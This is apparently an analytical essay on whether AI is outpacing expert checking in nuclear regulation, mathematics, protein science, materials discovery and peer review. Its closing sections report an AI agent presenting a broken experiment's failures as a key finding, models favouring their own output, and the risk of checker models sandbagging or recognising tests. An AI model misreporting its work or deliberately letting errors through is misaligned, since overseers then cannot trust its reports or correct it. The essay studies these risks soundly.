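The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has fewer experts but expects a big increase in applications for new types of reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Officials also blamed competition from industry.

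The agency could have tried harder to attract people. A 2024 law allowed it to hire specialists directly, pay them more and give them bonuses. By July 2026 it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 staff, but hadn't used its powers to hire directly or raise pay. Officials said they had just reorganised the agency and first needed to work out which skills it lacked.

The NRC has been fairly cautious about AI. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency's latest inventory lists only four uses of AI, including Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI. The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, says that AI doesn't replace expertise but can give experts more time to use it. She wants inspectors to spend less time on paperwork and new employees to draw easily on decades of institutional knowledge.

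AI is also getting closer to the technical reviews themselves. The NRC is trying out its internal AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment facility, and staff use Copilot to help with licensing reviews. The agency now cuts its estimates of review times and resources by at least 15 per cent. In June 2026, an NRC official said that AI was taking months off review times (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

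*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects much larger reductions. It estimates that an AI-assisted process could shorten nuclear regulatory reviews by 65 per cent and reduce the labour they require by up to 77 per cent. If labour fell that far, the NRC could use the spare hours to examine each reactor more carefully, or it could manage with about a quarter of the reviewers. All these figures measure time and labour. Judging the effect on safety would also require data on how many errors reviewers catch with and without the tools.

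In a demonstration for the Department of Energy, an AI tool called Gordian, made by the company Everstar, wrote one chapter of a reactor licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, while a team of people would normally need four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed the chapter and found it to be what one would expect of a first version. But the tool had some trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range.

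Confusing a reactor coolant's normal temperature range with its safety limit is a serious error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coolant normally runs at 300 to 350 °C and must never exceed 400 °C. If a document gives 350 °C as the safety limit, the reactor may shut down more often than it needs to. If it gives 400 °C as the top of the normal range, operators could run the reactor with no safety margin. A reviewer can't spot either error from how the document looks, and has to know what the numbers mean.

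Specialists had written the safety documents Gordian worked from and detailed instructions for each step. The tool found missing and inconsistent information in those documents, which human reviewers might have overlooked. The department intends to have AI write first drafts and experts refine and review them. This would assist experts rather than replace them as long as they have enough time, but if each 208-page draft takes a day to produce, they could soon have more to read than they can examine properly.

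The public evidence that AI is replacing scientists is weaker for medicines. FedScoop reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has AI pilots meant to address a staff "shortage". Using AI because there aren't enough people comes close to replacing them. But the department does much more than review drugs, so this doesn't establish that AI is doing the work of missing FDA scientists.

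### Officials who expect AI to cut jobs

A few officials do cite AI as a reason to employ fewer people. The clearest example is James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer. In FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*, he said that AI makes NNSA more efficient, so the agency can probably reduce the number of people supporting its mission. He added that nobody wants to hear that, but he would "absolutely do that".

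Wolff runs the agency's information technology, so he may have in mind the jobs of programmers and support staff. His agency has described one use of AI in similar terms. The Energy Department said that when it automated some of its emergency operations, AI took the place of a large team that would otherwise have had to write the software. If that team was never hired, layoff figures would not include those jobs.

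Kayla Gunter, a senior NNSA official in the same field, is less blunt. She says that AI won't necessarily take over jobs but that jobs will shift, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NNSA eyes human machine teaming to boost mission efficiency*. At the weather service, the assistant chief information officer, Beckie Koonge, said it would be irresponsible to claim that nobody would lose their job. All three work in information technology, and none of them was announcing cuts to scientific staff. They may be quicker than scientists to see what AI can do, or they may underestimate what scientists know.

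Across the whole government, people usually left first and AI came in afterwards. In August 2025, after large cuts, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said the administration hoped AI could make up for some of the losses (Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025)). In December 2025, he told FedScoop that he had yet to see AI or any other technology completely displace a person.

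Staff cuts can even make AI harder to use. GAO found that the US tax agency had lost so many people that it might not be able to benefit from the technology. This is a practical argument against replacing staff with AI, since somebody has to choose the tools, connect them to the data and check whether they work.

### What staffing records can't settle

Barbaccia's observation is a weak test of whether AI is replacing people. If AI took over a fifth of everybody's work in an office of ten scientists, the manager might not replace two who retired. AI wouldn't have displaced any individual, and the office would record two voluntary retirements, but it would have permanently lost two people who could have checked AI's results. Lawmakers have proposed making agencies report layoffs linked to AI, but that wouldn't cover these retirements either.

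Most departures at NNSA and the NRC were voluntary and coincided with big changes in federal policy, so AI probably didn't drive them. We can't tell from the records how many of the empty posts will stay empty because of AI. The weather service at least has a hiring target that outsiders can track.

The agencies also lack good records of what they have lost. NNSA stopped its workforce planning in 2025, and a separate report, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026), called for more action to plan NNSA's investments in scientific staff and facilities. The NRC has repeatedly delayed a tool for identifying its critical staffing needs. Counting engineers doesn't show whether the last person who understood a particular safety calculation has retired.

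Secrecy makes the weapons laboratories the hardest to judge. The public can read about a successful balloon drop, but not about an error in a classified AI calculation or who caught it. Useful evidence would include how many designers each laboratory employs, how much AI output they review and how often they reject it. Some of this could be published without revealing anything about a weapon. Bureaucracy Times says GAO plans to publish another review of NNSA's workforce planning in early 2027, which may show whether NNSA intends to fill its vacant posts.

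## What has happened to checking in research fields that rely on AI?

Academic fields do much of their checking in public, whereas outsiders can't see how often a weapons laboratory rejects an AI's calculation. Mathematics, protein science and materials science have all received far more AI results than people could have produced by hand. Of these results, formal proofs are the easiest to check and new materials are the hardest, with predicted protein structures in between. Checking a predicted structure by experiment can take months, but each prediction comes with a fairly good estimate of its own reliability.

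### Mathematics has proofs that hardly anyone has understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026).

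OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. The 17 faulty manuscripts are only about 2 per cent of the 722, but their faults were found within four days, when hardly anybody had read the rest.

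Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Some of that code covers only part of a paper, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. For those results, the theorem is correct as written in the code. Somebody still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem, but for the result on the zeta function this means reading only nine lines.

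Checking a proof by machine can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines of Lean. His computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The main complaint from mathematicians is that they don't understand results that are already proved. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told Aaronson that the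 paper was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an AI model to state one of the proof's main steps clearly, it had to piece the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call most of OpenAI's written explanations "impenetrable". All seven work on formal proofs, so they don't object to machine checking, but they argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. When an AI company produced Lean code for a theorem about packing spheres, the people already working on that project found it easier to start again, with help from AI, than to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues also name AI results that were done well, including one on the zeros of the zeta function, and say other mathematicians have since built on them.

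How much this matters depends on what people want from the theorem. An engineer can safely use a proved formula without following the proof, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to a new problem has to know why it works. Aaronson isn't aware of any direct practical use for the new results, but expects uses to come once people understand the ideas behind them. So the gap in understanding may slow later discoveries, but it doesn't make the proved theorems less reliable.

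The gap between what AI has produced and what people have checked could take a long time to close. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which comes to about 1,100 hours for all 372 results. If three specialists each spent a month on every one of the 722 papers, the work would take about 180 person-years. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton expects to need months just for the problems in his own area.

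OpenAI seems to accept that publishing papers isn't enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company had called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published three weeks after the first release, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding AI's major results, and it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand its next three discoveries.

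AI has also improved the checking of human work. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof initially had problems, and the repaired version filled more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, it passed formal verification in November 2026. Axiom reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

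There is little sign that mathematicians have become worse at checking, but some worry about their successors. Henry Bradford writes in Proofs and Prompts that learning to contribute to mathematics takes years of effort, and that bright young people may no longer have a reason to make that effort. If he is right, then after machines have taken over the proofs, the field could have trouble finding people who can read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind a theorem like Axiom's.

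### Protein predictions come with a warning label

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters used to spend months or years finding the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 2, the system that Jumper, Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A public database now offers more than 200 million of the system's predictions.

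AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, giving every amino acid a score from 0 to 100 for how well its immediate surroundings should match an experiment. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, while scores below 50 often mark a stretch with no fixed shape. A second measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how accurately the parts are positioned relative to each other. For example, a protein might have two compact halves that both score 95, joined by a loose link. The predicted structure shows the halves at a definite angle, but if the predicted error between them is 20 ångströms (more than ten times the length of a typical chemical bond), the angle is little better than a guess. A user who checks only the first score would not know that the angle is unreliable.

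The confidence scores are useful but can be wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with maps from X-ray experiments. To keep the comparison fair, the maps were made without reference to any existing model of the protein. The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published experimental structures. Some parts predicted with very high confidence were clearly wrong.

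Some of the mismatch between AlphaFold's predictions and experiment arises because the same protein can bend slightly differently in different crystals. When experimenters had solved a protein in two crystal forms, the two structures typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from experiment by 1.0 ångströms.

Proteins that switch between two shapes are a harder case. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold on 98 of them in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*. In 94 per cent of cases it found one of the known shapes and missed the other. Its confidence score was still moderate to high for 74 per cent of the amino acids in the parts that switch. A user could not tell from the score that a second shape existed, and researchers had to discover that by experiment.

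A prediction can still be good enough for a particular job. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that would bind to either of two receptors. They found binding molecules about as often with AlphaFold's predicted structures as with experimental ones.

### Have the experimenters gone?

Researchers still determine many protein structures by experiment, which suggests that AlphaFold has not made experimenters unnecessary. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive for these structures, receives well over 10,000 a year. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. This doesn't prove that AlphaFold caused the increase, because productive laboratories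 may have been quicker to adopt it, but it is evidence against a decline in the field. Many structural biologists have moved on to harder subjects, such as large complexes of proteins and proteins in the middle of a movement.

Part of the reason is that a prediction helps experimenters interpret their own data. X-rays passing through a protein crystal leave a pattern of spots. Detectors record the brightness of the spots but not the timing of the waves, and reconstructing the protein's shape requires both. One traditional remedy is to put heavier atoms into the protein and measure how the pattern changes. Another is to start from a good guess at the structure. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) went back to 215 structures that experimenters had solved with a version of the heavy-atom method, and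 found that AlphaFold's guesses would have been enough for 87 per cent of them.

So experimenters now have less reason to practise the heavy-atom method. They still need it for the remaining 13 per cent, which are presumably the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. A skill can fade because it is rarely needed, as happened with Fogbank. It is harder to find out whether young crystallographers still learn the method well than to count the structures they deposit.

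The clearest threats to facilities have come from the loss of funding. In 2015, before AlphaFold existed, the US National Institutes of Health ended the Protein Structure Initiative, which had paid for researchers to determine protein structures on a large scale. The field's best blind test is CASP, a long-running competition in which researchers predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. *Science* reported in August 2025 that CASP was close to ending because its grant from the same agency had run out. Without new experiments and a test of this kind, biologists would find it much harder to tell whether the next system's confidence scores are reliable.

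### What had the robots made?

In November 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that their AI system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of which should be stable according to calculations. On the same day, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the robotic A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In 17 days, it had apparently made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

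Specialists in solid-state chemistry soon objected to both papers. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of GNoME's stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions contained scarce radioactive elements or were close variants of known materials. Cheetham and Seshadri thought structures with no demonstrated use shouldn't count as materials. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, doesn't claim that the calculations were wrong.

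Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed all of A-Lab's claimed successes and concluded that it had discovered no new materials (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). About two-thirds of its products were probably already-known disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

A crystal might contain equal numbers of two metals, A and B, which alternate if the crystal is ordered and are placed at random if it is disordered. Both versions have the same chemical formula, but the ordered one may be new while the disordered one was reported decades ago. The predictions had put every element in its own fixed position, partly because modeling disorder takes a lot of computation. Ordering often produces extra peaks in an X-ray pattern, so researchers can usually tell the two apart by examining the data carefully. A-Lab's software had still matched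 its patterns to the ordered structures, and Leeman and colleagues judged that this kind of automatic analysis wasn't yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human could analyse the X-ray data better. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did mix and heat the powders without help, but it does less to justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

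The critics needed to know very little about AI. Textbooks explain that atoms can share a position in a crystal, so anyone could have put that into the software as a rule. It takes more practice to see that a computer's fit to an X-ray pattern is poor, or that a simpler structure would fit as well. The critics also had to know, or know how to find out, which compounds other chemists had already made. And they needed the data, which the A-Lab team had published. If the work had been secret, only its own reviewers could have raised the problem, and the paper had passed peer review.

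Later software addressed some of this criticism. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft system that accounts for disorder when checking whether a structure is new. As a demonstration, the team had a laboratory make one of MatterGen's designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that the product was a disordered compound known since 1972, and that it had been in MatterGen's training data. Even with better rules, checking the result required someone who knew the older literature.

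Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38 per cent reported any method for checking whether their results were new. Most of those systems do computing research, so the figure is weak evidence about chemistry. A wrong claim of novelty is fairly harmless compared with a wrong claim of safety, but mistaking one crystal structure for another, the error behind A-Lab's claims, could matter a great deal in a battery or a reactor part.

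### More ideas than anyone can test

For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

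These are scientists' own estimates, and the study came from MIT FutureTech and two AI developers, Google and Google DeepMind. The result about backlogs is a little more believable because an AI company wouldn't obviously want it. A longer list of ideas isn't bad in itself. A chemist with 50 ideas and time to test ten can pick the best ten, as long as the chemist (or the AI) can tell which those are.

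AI may also affect which questions people ask. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

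The narrowing is small, and the comparison can't show that AI caused it, since ambitious scientists may both use AI and choose popular topics. Most of the period also predates today's language models. The narrowing could improve or weaken checking. More people are around to notice an error in a crowded topic, but unpopular topics, including some critical science, may lose the few people who know them well.

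### Who reads all the papers?

Journals and conferences rely on scientists to review one another's work, usually without pay. This reviewing workload was already rising before ChatGPT was released. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues found in *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024) that the number of articles indexed each year grew by about 47 per cent between 2016 and 2022, much faster than the number of scientists.

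Language models have added to the work of checking papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for signs of AI writing in papers on three large preprint servers, which publish work before peer review. After researchers appeared to start using AI, they posted about a third more papers on one server and over 50% more on the other two. Good writing also became a worse guide to quality. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Editors who used to reject a carelessly written manuscript after one page may now have to read the methods to judge it.

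The effect on checking has probably been greatest in machine learning. The ICLR conference received almost 20,000 submissions for 2026, up from fewer than 12,000 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the conference's roughly 76,000 peer reviews in full. Detectors make mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but authors had already complained about reviews with invented citations and odd requests. Elsewhere, people have tried to limit the number of papers. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) includes news of a "preprint cap" at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science.

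### Producing more while understanding less

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned of something like this in 2024. Their paper *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* argued that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, even if it stopped making factual mistakes. They explain the argument in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*.

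Messeri and Crockett reviewed what scientists hoped to do with AI and found four roles for it: standing in for human subjects in experiments, summarising the literature and suggesting hypotheses, analysing large amounts of data, and judging the quality of other research. They fear that if AI takes on these roles widely, science will become like a farm with one crop, efficient but vulnerable to disease. Scientists would favour questions that suit AI, and AI would replace people who approach problems in different ways. An error in one widely used model could then spread through many fields, with fewer people likely to question it.

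Scientists might not notice, because of three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** People think they understand something when they only have access to someone or something that can explain it. Earlier experiments had found this with search engines.
- **Exploratory breadth.** People think they are considering every possible question, but they are considering only the ones AI can handle.
- **Objectivity.** People think AI has no point of view, or that it represents all of them.

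The materials dispute fits the second of these rather well. A list of 2.2 million structures looks like an enormous exploration, and chemists had to point out how many entries were closely related to known compounds. Hao and colleagues' findings also fit, though the narrowing they measured is modest. The first illusion fits mathematics badly. Mathematicians haven't mistaken a proof for understanding, and many complained on the first day that they couldn't follow the proofs. Perhaps their habit of asking why a theorem is true, as well as whether it is, protected them. Researchers who mainly want predictions may have less reason to ask why.

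One reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always depended on work they don't understand. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. If that counts as knowledge, then scientists who rely on AI may also have knowledge, rather than an illusion of it. But at least one physicist understood each part of that experiment and could answer questions about it. With some AI results there may be no such person, as Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games proof.

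Another reply is that AI can add to human understanding. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues suggested in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) that AI might work like a microscope, revealing things that people then explain, or might inspire new ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in *Proofs and Prompts*. He had developed a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics, and OpenAI's model used it on two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. This is also evidence against the idea that AI must narrow the range of approaches, at least in mathematics, where it draws on papers from every specialty.

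Messeri and Crockett's evidence for the illusions comes mostly from psychology experiments on other people and other tools, so it doesn't show how often working scientists fall for them. Crockett uses machine learning in her own research and proposes a moderate remedy, that funders and journals should support a variety of methods, including some that can't use AI.

### A lack of time or a lack of skill?

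An error can go unnoticed because nobody competent checked the work or because the people who checked it were no longer competent. One could test which is true by giving reviewers a sample of papers with planted errors and as much time as they liked. The field would be short of skill if they still missed the errors and short of time if they found them.

Nobody has run this test across a whole field, but some of the public disputes come close. Once crystallographers looked hard at A-Lab's data, they found the faults quickly. Mathematicians expect to be able to follow OpenAI's proofs if they have months to do it, and structural biologists can still show where AlphaFold is wrong. These fields mostly lack time, which also fits the growing backlogs and overloaded reviewers. For the institutions that worry people most, this is better news than a shortage of specialists would be, because they can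 make up for a lack of time fairly quickly by slowing the AI down, paying for more reviews or building more laboratories, while training a specialist takes about ten years.

The evidence on skill is weaker than it looks, however, because almost all the critics in these disputes learned their subject before AI could do much of it. We can't tell from their success how the next generation will manage. Time pressure can also lead to a lack of skill. A conference reviewer who has six papers and one weekend may let a chatbot write the reviews, and so miss six chances to practise finding what is wrong with a paper.

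## Could AI do the checking, or keep the knowledge?

The strongest argument against this worry is that an institution may be able to lose most of its experts safely, because machines will check the results and keep the knowledge. Engineering suffered no obvious harm when people stopped calculating square roots by hand. If research fields lack time for checking more than they lack skill, a machine that reviews a paper in minutes seems the obvious remedy. AI reviewers already find errors that human reviewers miss, and a language model can process more of a laboratory's records than any employee will ever read.

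The arithmetic supports this case. In the earlier example, a laboratory had 3,000 AI outputs, 60 of which contained a serious error. The staff had time to read only 200 and missed about 58 of the errors. An AI checker that read everything and caught 70 per cent of the errors would miss 18. Even one that caught only 30 per cent would miss 42, still fewer than the staff missed.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

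Researchers usually test AI reviewers by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 planted errors, each undermining a main claim of its paper. The best model, GPT 5, identified 39.1 per cent of them when it could make ten guesses.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60 per cent of 90 planted errors. The checker also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen published papers about AI, where no errors had been planted. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of the 86 as substantive too. This is good evidence that AI can catch mistakes that human authors and reviewers missed.

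*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 357 planted errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. One was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several language models with tools that recompute numbers, check equations and look up cited papers. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which got similar instructions but no tools. The last column shows what share of each system's flags on unaltered papers were clearly false.

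| Field and system | Citation errors found | Number errors found | Mathematics errors found | General errors found | All errors found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 3% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 3% |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% | 4% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% | 13% |

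Newer models would probably do better still. The results also varied widely with the model and the instructions. When the researchers asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, found 28.8 per cent after this short request and 61 per cent after detailed instructions. It ran no code after the short request, and even after the detailed instructions it never downloaded a cited paper. Two smaller models built for reviewing found less than 3 per cent of the errors. One had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, which presumably taught it what a review looks like but not how to check a paper.

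False alarms were rare overall, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics software classified the flags as true or false, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

Even correct flags take time to deal with. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. At that rate, the laboratory with 3,000 outputs would receive about 21,000 flags, and someone who knows the subject would have to decide which of them mattered.

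These tests may also overstate the AI's ability. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, AI models planted the errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which used a similar method, warns that such errors may be the kinds AI models easily notice. A manual audit of that paper's planted errors found that 82.5 per cent were genuine, but it couldn't show that they were the ones experts care about most. Zubeldia and colleagues also didn't include missing controls or inadequate experiments among their errors, because it is hard to judge objectively whether a reviewer is right about them. A safety analysis that overlooks a way for a reactor to fail has a fault of this kind. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't give the altered papers to human referees either, so nobody knows whether the best AI would have done better than the referees.

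### When checkers miss the same errors

An institution could use a second AI to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 10 per cent, and the second checker is a waste of money. For the cases in between:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

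Here m is the share of errors each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share both miss is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. These two checkers would let through 55 of 1,000 errors, compared with 10 for two independent checkers.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a pair of models should be judged by whether the second exposes the first one's errors. It also separates cases where both models give the same wrong answer from cases where they give different wrong answers, which at least show that something needs attention.

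Different models' errors seem to overlap a lot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the comparison may not be fair.

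*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated unknown quantities. If n estimates all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging them is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 30 estimates, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65. A panel of 30 models was therefore worth less than two independent estimators. Choosing models from different families didn't clearly help.

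Both studies measured errors in numerical answers, and the second used only small models, so putting their correlations into the formula for missed errors would be guesswork. The closest example from research is still Schwartz's calculation, in which three companies' models caught many of one another's mistakes but sometimes all missed the same terms. That suggests a second AI is worth having, though it can't reduce missed errors as much as its own detection rate implies.

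A mediocre human checker may then be more useful than you would expect from their detection rate. Suppose an AI checker misses 10 per cent of errors. If a second AI also misses 10 per cent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two together miss 5.5 per cent. If the second checker is instead a person who misses 40 per cent, but independently of the AI, the two together miss only 4 per cent. In practice, a person's misses won't be fully independent of the AI's, because some errors are hard for everyone and because people who see the AI's verdict first tend to follow it. People also cost far more per page. But an institution that judged its staff only by whether they beat the AI could easily dismiss people who were still catching errors that the AI missed.

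### Judging its own work

A checker also has to recognise when somebody else's answer is better. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If this holds in a laboratory, an AI might keep its own analysis even when an expert's correction is better.

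*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the models' limit on text length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That result should have made a checker suspicious, and an experienced researcher would probably have asked first whether the experiment was broken.

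Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, so the results may not carry over to physics. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Models are still improving and will probably reach that level on other tasks.

### Why a checker has to be honest

A skilled checker is no use if it doesn't report the errors it finds. Institutions already worry that bribes and conflicts of interest will keep human auditors from doing so. With AI the concern is misalignment, meaning that a model's aims differ from the ones its developers intended. Such a model might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. If it let through a few errors, they would look just like ordinary misses.

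Tests with planted errors measure how well a model checks work while it is being tested. If the model can distinguish a test from real work, its score may not show how it behaves the rest of the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation, saying that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate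 for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A model's limited ability is a reasonable basis for trusting it not to cause a catastrophe, but that basis weakens as the model becomes skilled enough to replace expert checkers.

The review is not evidence that any model has hidden a scientific error. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's report also contains a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well have made good points, but its approval can't show whether it is honest.

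### One model for three laboratories

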